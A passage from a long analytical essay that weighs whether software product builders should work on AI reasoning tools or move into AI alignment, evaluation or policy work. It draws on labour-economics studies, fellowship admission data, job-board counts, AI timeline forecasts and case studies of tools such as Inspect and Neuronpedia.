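Product builders will find more encouragement in the profile's list of things to do. Besides engineers, projects need operations staff, product managers, and people to make demos, win over stakeholders, design interfaces that appeal to decision makers and find out what users want. Qureshi says that someone without technical expertise could even found a project. There is also work to do on benchmarks, training data and the privacy worries that put users off. Government agencies need help fitting tools into their existing procedures, and a former civil servant might do this better than a designer.

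People who aren't ready to move can learn the skills needed to start a project while working at any harmless technology company. An engineer who wants to leave consumer apps could stay another year and still follow this advice.

Qureshi's main evidence that useful technology arrives late is the Covid vaccine. The underlying mRNA technology worked by the mid-2000s, but no vaccine arrived until late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example shows a long delay, but it also shows how quickly money and talent can arrive once a crisis creates demand. It therefore supports recruiting builders in advance only if a shortage of builders caused the delay.

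Qureshi, Acelas and Forethought all agree that the field needs more people, but their agreement is closer to one judgement than to three. Qureshi's profile draws extensively on Forethought's article and thanks Vaintrob for her input. Acelas reread the article while preparing to meet Vaintrob at a conference, and became a recruiter soon afterwards. The profile is more informative where it departs from Forethought, because 80,000 Hours knew the argument well and was still more cautious. Qureshi allows, though, that 80,000 Hours may be underrating the field.

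### Can someone else design the interface?

OscarD's comment objected more directly to moving product builders. He asked which of the inputs to an AI tool should come from people in the existential risk community. Their project notes and drafts would help train an automated alignment researcher, but collecting them wouldn't take long. Judging the system's output would require their research taste. He thought they could leave interfaces to human or AI contractors, or feed their own data into existing apps.

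He also expected the market to build most reasoning tools, because politicians would want to know which policies will be popular and companies would pay for help negotiating a merger. He concluded that automating research on AI safety, governance and strategy would provide most of the value, since companies have less incentive to do it and the community has an advantage. If people were divided in proportion to value, fewer than 28 of his 55 would work on reasoning tools.

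The authors replied that it would be surprising if nobody in the community had a comparative advantage in designing interfaces. They said outsourcing was a question of tactics, and the work could still be a priority even if it only meant spending a lot of money. They accepted that interfaces might not hold back automated alignment research, but didn't agree that this was clearly the most important application. They said markets would build reasoning tools eventually, but getting them a little sooner could matter, and the most useful ones might not be the most profitable. They also argued that, by his reasoning about incentives, safety research would get done anyway too, because whoever is winning the race to build advanced AI has an obvious interest in it.

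OscarD then explained that he was dividing tasks by whether they needed a lot of context, shared values and strategic thinking. Interface design seemed to him comparatively easy to give to someone without these, which would free the people who had them for other work. But he admitted that he knew almost nothing about interface design and context might be very useful for it.

OscarD and the authors were partly answering different questions, since OscarD was asking what the community as a whole should do and the authors were asking what a particular member should do. Contractors could design interfaces, but that doesn't give a designer in the community anything better to do if they would make a poor researcher. OscarD's advice looks right for an experienced alignment researcher who happens to enjoy design.

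Whether contractors could do the job depends on the tool. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, an essay on why good interfaces are often hard to get, counts most websites and mobile apps as simple cases, in which the designer mainly has to communicate accurately how the thing works. The hard cases, such as law, are those where what people want is structured very differently from the system itself. A research assistant's search page is probably close to the simple end. But if a tool tells a minister how likely a new AI model is to be dangerous, somebody has to decide whether it shows one number or a range, how prominently it displays contrary evidence, and what it does when it has no good basis for an estimate. These decisions affect how far the minister trusts the answer, and the team will probably change several of them after watching people use a prototype.

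Cheap software makes it easier to outsource the code, but someone still has to decide what the code should do. A contractor could make those decisions only with someone who understands AI risk on hand, because nobody can write a full brief in advance, and that takes up the time outsourcing was supposed to save. Scarce expertise alone wouldn't rule out outsourcing, since people hire lawyers every day.

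The authors have the stronger argument on interfaces, at least for tools that advise on serious and uncertain matters. But OscarD's case for a small number still holds, because a project may need only one or two people who understand both design and AI risk, and can hire the rest of the team. The authors don't explain in their replies why the right share is 30% instead of 5%.

Cotra's interview partly supports each side on incentives. Her doubts about how good AI will be at reasoning and negotiation count against OscarD's belief that the market will supply these tools by default. But she also thinks that if AI companies' plans to use AI for safety fail, the most likely reason is that they used too little of it for safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able AI workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. If so, the leading company's self-interest won't guarantee enough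 safety research, and OscarD was right to want more people working on it.

### Taste and fit

Acelas had a more personal reason for choosing tools, which was not wanting to work against the aims of reasonable people who had thought about the same topics. Acelas accepted that people sometimes have to take a stand on important issues, but couldn't bear constantly wondering whether that stand was right.

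A feeling like this counts as fit if it changes how much someone gets done. A policy adviser who lies awake doubting the bill they are working on will probably do worse work than one who doesn't. Acelas's record suggests the effect can be large. Earlier in 2025, Acelas held five contract roles at once, partly out of affection for the managers and a wish not to disappoint them. In the first month or so of recruiting, though, enthusiasm wasn't enough, and Acelas was "not entirely proud" of the results.

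But the unease that drove Acelas out of AI governance also reflected an opinion that permanent restrictions were premature. If that opinion is right, everyone has a reason to avoid that kind of policy work, even people who wouldn't feel uneasy doing it. If it's wrong, the work is valuable and Acelas is a poor fit for it. Someone who counts the same worry twice, first as a sign that policy work has little value and again as a sign that they are a poor fit for it, will make tools look better than they are.

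A dislike of conflict also rules out less alignment and policy work than it seems to. It is a reason to avoid lobbying, and perhaps a job telling AI companies that their models are unsafe, but not a reason to choose tools over most interpretability research or over drafting technical standards that everyone wants.

The advice to identify high-impact options first and then choose among them by fit can also allow for taste. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who would choose among such options partly by how much energy one feels to work on them. So taste can decide between a tools startup and an evaluation team, but only if they are about equally valuable.

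Cotra's experience suggests that energy for work depends on much smaller things than the choice of field. She told 80,000 Hours that she had underrated how much her immediate surroundings mattered, especially her manager. After a four-month sabbatical, she returned to Open Philanthropy under a different manager and found that she worked more and that the work felt easier. When she later considered moving, she did a trial at METR and paid attention to the people and the rhythm of the work. A builder's misery on one safety team is therefore better evidence about that team than about alignment work in general.

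### What a percentage assumes

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, written by a student, estimates the value of one more early-career safety researcher. It multiplies the researcher's reduction in risk by the number of people at stake, then converts the result into an equivalent donation to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply. The estimate is about $5.1 million a year.

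A month later, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the student had put the group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75%, when it was actually 25%. Correcting that figure alone would raise the value of the researcher's work about 33 times. The student now recommends the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The post compares safety research with global health charities, so a builder can't use it to choose between alignment and tools. One commenter objected that the model leaves out the chance that safety research does harm, for example by making AI easier to sell, though tools carry a similar risk.

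The post's dollar figure is less useful here than its assumption that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by the same proportion, 5% by default. If the same pattern holds for tools, with a different proportion, and people are interchangeable, the best split divides people between the fields in proportion to how much doubling each field's effort cuts the risk.

Putting 30% of people on tools is therefore right if doubling the work on tools would reduce risk 43% as much as doubling all the other work (30 divided by 70). Putting 5% there is right if it would reduce risk about 5% as much (5 divided by 95), and putting half there is right if the two doublings would reduce risk equally. Nobody has measured what a doubling achieves in either field, and the student admits making up the figure for safety research. Forethought and OscarD could still argue directly about how the two doublings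 compare.

Their disagreement may matter little to the next person who moves. If 40 of the 1,100 people in AI safety already worked on AI tools, both sides would want a 41st. They would disagree about adding more people only after the 55th, though OscarD would probably want most of the first 55 to work on automating safety research.

The post also accounts for differences in how much people produce. Using data on how unevenly Norwegian academics publish, it assumes that new researchers produce 30% of the field's average output in their first two years and 70% in the next two. The student expected to have about 3.6 working years before AI could do the job, so as a new researcher they would produce about 1.7 years' worth of average output. A product builder who matched the average person in tools from the first day would produce 3.6 years' worth. On those numbers, alignment would have to be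 about 2.1 times as valuable per person to be the better choice.

That is a real argument for staying close to one's existing skills when time is short. But it treats an engineer with ten years' experience like a new graduate, and running evaluations may take much less than four years to learn. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an analysis of career advice from 80,000 Hours and similar groups, says that checking whether the advice does good would require data on how often people's moves succeed and how good the candidates are, but those data aren't available.

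## Studies of what people lose when they change fields

There are no data on people who move into AI safety, so the nearest evidence comes from other workers who changed fields. Economists have measured how much pay people lose when they change occupation and how much influence scientists lose when they change topic. In both cases people lose more the further they move, but the losses are much larger in science. This matters to a builder because running evaluations resembles an ordinary engineering job, while alignment theory resembles academic research.

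### How far apart two jobs are

Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, used social security records to follow more than 100,000 German employees from 1975 to 2001. Their data on what people did at work came from a survey of about 30,000 employees at a time, which asked whether they performed each of 19 tasks, such as repairing, selling or planning. From the answers, they calculated the share of workers in each of 64 occupations who performed each task. For example, 91% of teachers teach or train others, and so do 34% of bakers.

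Two occupations are close if their workers do the same tasks in similar proportions. If *a* is the share of workers who do a task in one occupation and *b* is the share in the other, then

distance = 1 − Σ(*a* × *b*) / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

where each sum covers all 19 tasks. The distance is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the occupations have no task in common. Moving from paper processing to printing is a distance of only 0.002, while moving from banking to unskilled construction work, the longest move in the data, is about 0.93. Most people who changed occupation stayed much closer to their old work than they would have by moving at random.

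A graduate who loses their job after ten years in an occupation can expect to lose 12.3% of their pay if they find similar work, and 30.1% if they have to take very different work. The estimates behind these figures amount to a simple sum. Each year in an occupation adds about 1% to pay that any change of occupation wipes out, and another 2.3% that people lose in proportion to the distance they move. After ten years, then,

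percentage of pay lost = 10 + 23 × *d*

where *d* is the distance as a fraction of the longest move in the data. Even the longest move costs only about a third of the worker's pay, because general experience keeps its value. After two years in an occupation, the longest move costs less than 7%, so a young builder has much less to lose than one with a decade of experience. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, the published version, attribute up to 52% of wage growth to skills that carry over between similar jobs.

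People choose whether and where to move, which makes these losses hard to interpret. Someone might take a distant job because they are unusually good at it, or because nobody closer to their old work would hire them. The loss figures come from workers whose plants had closed. They didn't choose to leave, but they did choose among the jobs open to them, so a designer persuaded to go into interpretability research might lose more than they did. The figures are also lower bounds, according to the study, because they leave out what workers lose by giving up jobs that suited them especially well.

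The data cover only men and exclude the self-employed and civil servants, so they are weak evidence about founders or government staff. They also don't show how well the most successful movers did, because the records don't show pay above a ceiling that almost 25% of graduates reached.

### Four moves from consumer software

A builder can apply the same formula to their own options. The table uses five broad tasks instead of 19, and the shares are guesses.

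| Job | Writing software | Talking to users or the public | Running experiments | Mathematics | Briefing and persuading | Distance from consumer software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer software | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Reasoning tools | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Evaluation software | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Legislative work | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
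| Alignment theory | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.73 |

At the German rates, an engineer with ten years' experience would lose about 24% of their pay by moving to legislative work and 28% by moving to alignment theory. The data has only 64 occupations, so a programmer who moved from shopping apps to evaluation software would probably not count as having changed occupation. Without the flat 10% loss for changing occupation, the move to evaluation software would reduce pay by about 4%, compared with less than 1% for a move to reasoning tools.

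If these guesses are roughly right, the premise that builders are much better at making tools is false for many engineers, though it is more plausible for designers. Suppose a designer's shares for the five tasks are 0.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0 and 0.4. The distance to evaluation software is then 0.42, and at the German rates the designer would lose about 20% of their pay by moving into that work. At a tools company they could keep designing. Legislative work is closer, at 0.28, because congressional staff also spend much of their time listening to people and explaining things.

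The formula doesn't account for subject matter. A memo about a privacy bill and a memo about a new checkout page both count as writing, although a good product manager might know nothing about privacy law. All four moves therefore look shorter than they are, including the move to reasoning tools, at least when those tools advise people about AI risk.

### Scientists who change topic

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured distance in a way that better captures subject knowledge. They used much the same formula to compare the journals cited in a scientist's new paper with those the scientist had cited before. For inventors, they made a similar comparison using the technology classes of patents. Across millions of papers and patents, work had less impact the further its authors had moved. Papers closest to their authors' earlier work had a 7.4% chance of being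 among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% for those furthest away.

The penalty for changing fields has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when outside events such as the Covid pandemic drew researchers to new topics, so it isn't just a result of weaker scientists switching fields.

Part of the penalty may arise because scientists overlook good work by people they don't know when choosing what to cite. A low citation count also doesn't make a result less useful. An evaluation that leads one AI company to delay a dangerous model could do enormous good without being cited. The study is therefore better evidence about alignment theory than about evaluations, because a theoretical idea doesn't do much good until other researchers take it up.

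Changing fields can also hurt people before they have a reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply for a doctorate in a new discipline are less likely to get in. It also reports suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in that discipline removes about three quarters of the disadvantage. A builder who wants to enter alignment research would probably benefit from working with an established researcher before applying for jobs.

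Admitted outsiders were less likely to graduate than other students. Some may have left for good jobs, but the result suggests that the admissions committees' doubts about outsiders had some basis. If the committees had been prejudiced, and had turned away outsiders who were as good as the insiders they admitted, the outsiders who got in should have done at least as well as everyone else.

In the same study, students who changed discipline were no more likely to produce exceptional research than those who stayed. This is the best evidence here on whether a few brilliant movers make up for a poor average. It gives builders less reason to expect that an outsider's view will lead them to a breakthrough in alignment theory. It is less relevant to a builder who joins an evaluation team to fix its unreliable software, because that builder brings a skill the team lacks.

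### What it costs to redirect researchers

Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, not how well they do afterwards. He used requests for applications from the US National Institutes of Health, which offer grants for research on topics the agency chose. His model of who applies allowed for scientists reacting to their likely competitors.

Scientists cared much more about how close the topic was to their own work than about the size of the grant. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile for similarity was about 100 times as large as the effect of being at the 80th. The abstract of the working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), says that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference",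 takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. ACSH, a US science advocacy group, gives a premium of only about 65% in its summary of the research. The extra funding needed is evidently large, but these figures don't establish how large.

That price reflects taste and the cost of new equipment as well as lost productivity. An engineer who already wants to work on AI risk has overcome much of the reluctance Myers measured, so his figures don't show that the engineer would be bad at alignment. The figures are more relevant to a funder trying to attract people who are happy in their current work. ACSH also reports that many scientists went back to their old interests when the grant ended, and a designer on a one-year alignment fellowship might do the same.

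Even so, paying people to change fields can be worthwhile. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that more productive scientists pursue the grants that pay for such moves, which may more than offset the extra cost.

### When a smaller output is worth more

By the earlier rule of multiplying fit by value, work in the new field has to be worth at least 1.14 times as much to make up for a loss of 12.3%, and at least 1.43 times as much to make up for a loss of 30.1%. If the scientists' penalty applies and only the most influential work does any good, the new work has to be worth about 3.4 times as much (7.4 divided by 2.2).

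The earlier example assumed, with an invented ratio, that an average recruit did 2.5 times as much good in alignment as in tools. At that ratio, an engineer who would be about average at making tools should run evaluations instead, because even the larger German loss is too small to cancel the advantage. The same engineer shouldn't attempt alignment theory if their chance of success there falls as much as it did for the scientists who moved furthest.

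These calculations compare people with their former selves, whereas fit compares them with the others who might take the job. An engineer could lose only 4% of their productivity by moving to evaluations and still be worse than METR's other applicants, if those applicants are exceptionally good. The same engineer could stand out at a tools company that attracts weaker candidates. The studies therefore can't rule out the fit of 2 for tools that gifted builders had in the earlier examples, but a builder would need some evidence of it beyond long experience in software.

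### Retraining when time may be short

People recover some of what they lose as they learn the new job. In Gathmann and Schönberg's estimates, each year in a new occupation builds occupation and task skills worth about 3.3% of pay. At that rate, it takes just under four years to make up a loss of 12.3%, and about nine to make up 30.1%. People probably become useful sooner than their pay recovers, since a good engineer might run evaluations competently within months. But someone who needs a doctorate before they can contribute to alignment theory will wait years.

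People who change fields may not have years to adjust. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to match a team of the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

Their main evidence is a METR report on how fast Anthropic is now making progress. They estimate from it that AI has sped up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. They haven't settled on an explanation for why the forecast was off. Their simple extrapolations of recent trends now mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

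Whether a deadline is short enough to favor existing skills depends on how long retraining takes. Suppose the 9 units of good that the earlier builder would add in alignment, and the 8 in tools, are yearly figures. Suppose also that they need six months to retrain for alignment and achieve nothing during that time, but can start on tools at once. They should build tools if they have less than 54 months, but choose alignment if they have many years, because the six months then hardly matter.

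That assumes people use the tools as soon as the builder starts work. A government department may take months to approve a forecasting system, buy it and learn to trust it, and the tool does no good in the meantime. The last column of the table assumes this takes nine months.

| Months left | Alignment after six months' retraining | Tools in use at once | Tools in use after nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
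| 12 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | 13.5 | 16 | 10 |
| 60 | 40.5 | 40 | 34 |

If a builder has a year left, the slow tool does less than half as much good as alignment work, even though the builder was ready to make it on the first day. For this builder, tools are the better choice only if people start using them within about five months. A research assistant for safety researchers who are already asking for one might meet that deadline, but a new product for cabinet ministers probably wouldn't.

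Alignment results can also take time to matter. An evaluation might within weeks affect a decision about releasing a model, but a new theory has to be developed and tested before an AI company adopts it. Short timelines therefore make alignment theory a worse choice for a builder, who would need a long time to learn it and then have a long wait for anyone to use the results.

Policy work can change the deadline. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI systems that they think companies aren't on track to align, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would give everyone else more time to retrain and get their tools adopted. This raises the value of policy work now, but mainly for people who already know how to do it. An engineer who joined a congressional office in January 2027 might spend much of the year learning how a bill becomes law.

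*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the forecast. It argues that the METR report is about automating AI research and isn't evidence that AI will then quickly overtake experts in everything else, since doing so might require data that is slow to collect. If Tadepalli is right, AI could take over much of the technical alignment work while officials still need better tools for reasoning about matters where AI remains weak. A builder who had just spent six months learning to run machine learning experiments would then have chosen badly.

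Other forecasts vary widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason to take the early dates seriously. The main exception was AI company leaders, whose six-month predictions would typically have taken six to 18 months to come true.

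For the builder in the table, the best choice with either 12 or 24 months is a tool that people will use immediately, followed by alignment work and then the slow tool. The builder therefore doesn't have to decide between the two figures. Before turning down an evaluation job, the builder should find out whether anyone is waiting to use what they plan to make.

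## Demand for software builders in alignment and policy

Builders who wouldn't be offered an evaluation job don't give one up by working on reasoning tools. Admission figures seem to support the premise that alignment and policy can spare most builders. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors for about three months, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Ryan Kidd (2025), who helps run MATS, gave these figures in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders*.

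### Crowding at the entrance

The 4.3% acceptance rate makes MATS look harder to enter than it is, because it includes everyone who started an application. About 7% of those who completed every stage got in. Summer 2022 is also an odd starting point, because MATS had never taken open applications before then.

Kidd says applications have grown by a factor of 1.8 a year. At that rate, the acceptance rate would have fallen from 33% to 5.7% in three years if MATS had added no places. MATS did add some, so applications must have grown even faster for part of that time. The number of researchers who go on to work in the field has grown by a factor of only 1.25 a year, so the number of applications per researcher rises by 44% a year.

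But the same people often apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same eight fellowships, and each fellowship has 40 places. Every fellowship will report an acceptance rate of 4%, yet 32% of the applicants can get a place somewhere.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It also expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish these programmes in 2026, about twice as many as work full time in the field. Junior researchers are evidently plentiful. Even so, many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so some applicants are rejected because the bar is high or because their applications were read hastily. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or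 engineers.

The new researchers mainly lack supervisors. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior staff was holding technical organisations back even when they had money. If each senior researcher can supervise three juniors, a team with two seniors has six junior places, however many people apply. Hiring a third senior researcher would add three more. The team will also become very choosy about juniors, because a bad hire would take up scarce supervision time.

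MATS's experience complicates this a little, because many people are willing to supervise. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026. MATS is short of mentors whom its selection committee rates highly, or perhaps of money and space for more of them.

An engineer with ten years in consumer apps would join the queue of juniors if they tried to become a researcher. If they worked as an engineer instead, they might need little supervision and be able to train other people, which would ease this bottleneck. The admission rate of a research fellowship is therefore a poor guide to their chances as an engineer.

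### Who employers struggle to find

Surveys of employers show mixed demand for builders. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the leaders of 38 organisations said they had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. They did not list software engineers. In May 2026, Todd told Qureshi (2026) that the organisations 80,000 Hours surveys often lack operations and communications staff, and that there is still a huge need for people in policy.

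One of the hiring profiles in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* closely resembles a good product engineer. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI risk, says these employers want engineers who have shipped good code at a big technology company or a fast-moving startup, and who can turn vague requirements into a working system. They don't ask for years of experience in AI safety, but they do want people who care about the risks and can explain why the work matters. Many of these employers can't match the pay at large technology companies.

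These findings are compatible, because a list of people who are hard to find leaves out those whom employers need but can find. A builder who takes a job that employers can already fill may only displace another good engineer. The survey suggests that a builder who is also good at running an organisation would do better to become a chief of staff. Product managers who have coordinated several teams may be more qualified for that job than they realise.

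Evaluation work can still use more people, at least at METR. Todd says METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that pace, the list would take roughly four to eight years to finish. He mentions this as a reason to donate, so it isn't clear whether METR lacks applicants or the money to pay them.

AI companies also need engineers to put safety research into practice. According to MATS's interviews, making a model less likely to produce harmful output without making it worse at coding or following instructions takes senior engineering skills that people usually learn over years in industry. But the companies mostly fill these jobs with existing staff, who already know the systems. A builder might have to join as an ordinary engineer and try to move to safety work later, and would be helping to build more powerful models in the meantime.

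Some people never move into safety work. One commenter on Kidd's post spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping recruit people to AI safety. Their clearest effect on anyone was that one participant left a job outside machine learning to work on making OpenAI's models more capable, and was still doing so years later. Kidd estimates that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies.

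Few of these surveys are independent of one another, or of the people who want more recruits. BlueDot ends its article by recommending its own course, and 80,000 Hours exists to help people change careers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from Kidd and MATS. Job adverts are a useful check because an employer who posts one must at least be considering hiring someone.

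### Counting the vacancies

The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 adverts for AI safety and security work between March 2023 and March 2026. Software engineering was among the main skills in 758 of them (21%), compared with 1,571 for research and 890 for policy. Almost half of the software adverts (362) also listed research skills, and 231 listed information security. Some may have listed both, so at least 165 software adverts listed neither, or about one a week.

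This is a fair number of openings for such a small field, but hardly enough for every engineer who might want one. Builders who learn security would have many more to choose from. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that AI companies asked for information security in nearly half of their adverts on the board, and that very few programmes train people for it.

The counts are much less useful to designers and product managers. The board has labels for law and finance, which each apply to about 1% of adverts, but none for design or product management. Some design and product jobs may be among the 5% of adverts labelled "other", and others may appear under software or management, so readers can't tell whether employers advertised several dozen design jobs or almost none.

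Experienced builders may also have more options than the 80,000 Hours job board shows. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found relatively few senior posts, but employers often said privately that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, so some senior jobs may not be advertised. A builder with ten years' experience therefore has reason to write to the organisations they admire as well as answering adverts.

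How much a builder would need to learn varies widely between jobs, and some require very little. For example, an advert on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* offered $110,000 to $185,000 for an engineer at Gray Swan, an AI security company, to take features from design to production.

| Post | What a builder would usually need to add |
|---|---|
| Product engineering at an AI security company | Little beyond some knowledge of AI systems |
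| Software for running evaluations | Knowledge of how researchers test models |
| Software for interpretability researchers | A researcher who knows what others need |
| Putting safety research into an AI company's models | Senior engineering experience, and often a job at the company already |
| Leading alignment research | A research record and good judgement about what to study |
| Technology fellowship in government | Interest in policy, and sometimes the right citizenship |
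| Leading policy work | Experience in government and a network there |
| Some specialist government posts | A law or policy degree |

Ought's appeal to product builders echoed the title of *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a post from 2021, when far fewer people were trying to enter the field. The newer evidence supports a narrower appeal to engineers who can work with little supervision.

### Whether builders should found organisations

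Some builders could start an organisation instead of competing for existing jobs. Kidd thinks the AI safety field needs many more founders but discourages them by giving researchers most of the status and often better pay. He also suspects that the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI are seldom the sort to start companies.

Kidd's main argument is that founders can help the field grow faster. He would like it to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require it to grow by a factor of 1.33 to 1.78 each year. At a factor of 1.25, it would become only six times larger. He argues that a good founder can recruit and train dozens of people, while another researcher adds only one. Kidd admits that his post contains "a lot of hot takes" and that, as a founder himself, he has a conflict of interest.

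Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He also favours more organisations, but he thinks growth alone is easy to get and often harmful. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could absorb a great many people, and he doubts that the world would be safer as a result. A founder who misunderstands the problem loses customers in an ordinary market but can still attract money and staff in AI safety, so founders there need their own understanding of what would reduce the risk. Habryka thinks people develop and demonstrate this understanding by writing in public, or by spending a long time with a mentor who does.

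Without it, he expects a young founder to end up making training environments, the practice tasks that AI companies use to improve their models. The founder might sell an exercise in navigating Wikipedia as a safety product because it makes a model state fewer falsehoods, though it mainly makes the model more capable.

Kidd replied that he knew of only two startups of this kind to come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. Habryka answered that selling training environments had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two. Another commenter thought some of these environments do good. For example, if models lied less about routine matters, a monitoring system could treat each lie as a serious warning.

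They also disagreed about how well MATS chooses people, which matters because Kidd wants to grow the field quickly and rely on selection to keep standards up. Habryka said half the participants in recent programmes couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd thought this was wrong and said mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. Someone who had attended two programmes a few years apart thought the later group was slightly weaker overall, with fewer outstanding people but also fewer very incompetent ones. Kidd and Habryka may both be right, because Kidd's measures mostly track technical ability and Habryka cares more about strategic judgement.

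Nobody has shown that founders are scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage, and offers a guess that a few dozen organisations start each year and perhaps a handful have much impact. It also reports that 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations, so research training produces founders. But incubators and funders look for credibility, which people usually earn through research, so someone whose main talent is product work may never get the chance to found an organisation.

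If Kidd is right, product builders should be able to found useful organisations without a research background, at least in areas such as advocacy, training and product development, where he thinks they can learn on the job. Habryka's view implies that many of them will drift towards whatever AI companies will pay for, unless they understand the risks well or work with someone who does. A MATS mentor in the discussion struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one founder who had deep experience in the field, but was happy for that founder to have a partner who lacked it.

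Neither argument favours reasoning tools over alignment. A founder could have Kidd's multiplying effect in either field. Habryka's warning also applies to a forecasting startup that begins by serving hedge funds and never serves the officials it was meant to help.

### Builders who made tools for safety researchers

Inspect, a widely used evaluation software package, shows how much an experienced builder can do for alignment. J.J. Allaire led its development after joining the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, as a staff engineer in 2024. He had previously created ColdFusion, an early programming language for websites, and founded RStudio, which makes software for statisticians. He had also co-founded the company behind Lose It!, a weight-loss app.

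Inspect lets researchers set up a multi-step test, run it on different models, score the results and keep a detailed log of what each model did. The institute made the code public in May 2024. Allaire (2024) explains in *Case study* that the institute did this so governments, safety organisations and AI companies could work together and check one another's methods.

More than 240 people have since contributed code, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. A METR engineer calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. The institute chose favourable testimonials, but Apollo Research, another evaluation group, also acted on its opinion. It stopped developing its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect.

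Allaire's example is strong evidence that product builders can make useful contributions to alignment. The researchers around him needed the kind of software he had been making for decades, so he didn't have to become an alignment theorist. His example is less encouraging for consumer-app designers, because he had spent much of his career making tools for programmers and data analysts. He also joined an institute that already knew what it wanted to test, so his success doesn't show that a builder could have chosen the right problem alone.

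Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what happens inside AI models, is better evidence on that point. Its creator, Johnny Lin, is a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup (Neuronpedia, 2026). *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes the site's early history. In 2023 Lin built a game in which players guessed what individual parts of a small language model responded to, and gave it pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than those written by GPT-4.

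The game worked as a product, but it served only one part of one research question. Lin dropped it in early 2024 under the direction of Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, and the site then focused on helping researchers examine models and share their results. According to Neuronpedia's announcement of the change, Lin worked full time on engineering, design and product, while Bloom gave high-level direction and helped with product management. By 2026 the site hosted work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

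This is close to what the MATS mentor recommended. Lin could build a product that people enjoyed using, and Bloom helped turn it into one that researchers needed. The partnership also supports a weak form of Habryka's argument, because Lin's first product was popular but went in a less useful direction. But Lin started the project himself, with informal advice from a researcher, and might never have found a partner like Bloom if he had waited until he understood the whole field.

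By March 2025, engineering had become the bottleneck. Lin said each collaboration with researchers took up his team's limited time. He released the code partly so that researchers could add the technical parts themselves while his team handled the interface and scaling. In at least one area of alignment, then, researchers had more ideas than builders could turn into software.

Docent, a tool that helps people analyse long records of what AI agents have done, comes from Transluce, a nonprofit lab. Its founder and chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, is a professor at Berkeley, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*. A single record can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes, so nobody can read many of them closely. Transluce says in a funding appeal that its technical staff include former startup founders as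 well as research scientists, and that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, METR and government evaluators. Docent shows that a lab led by researchers can make good use of builders, but it doesn't show how much of the tool's success is due to them.

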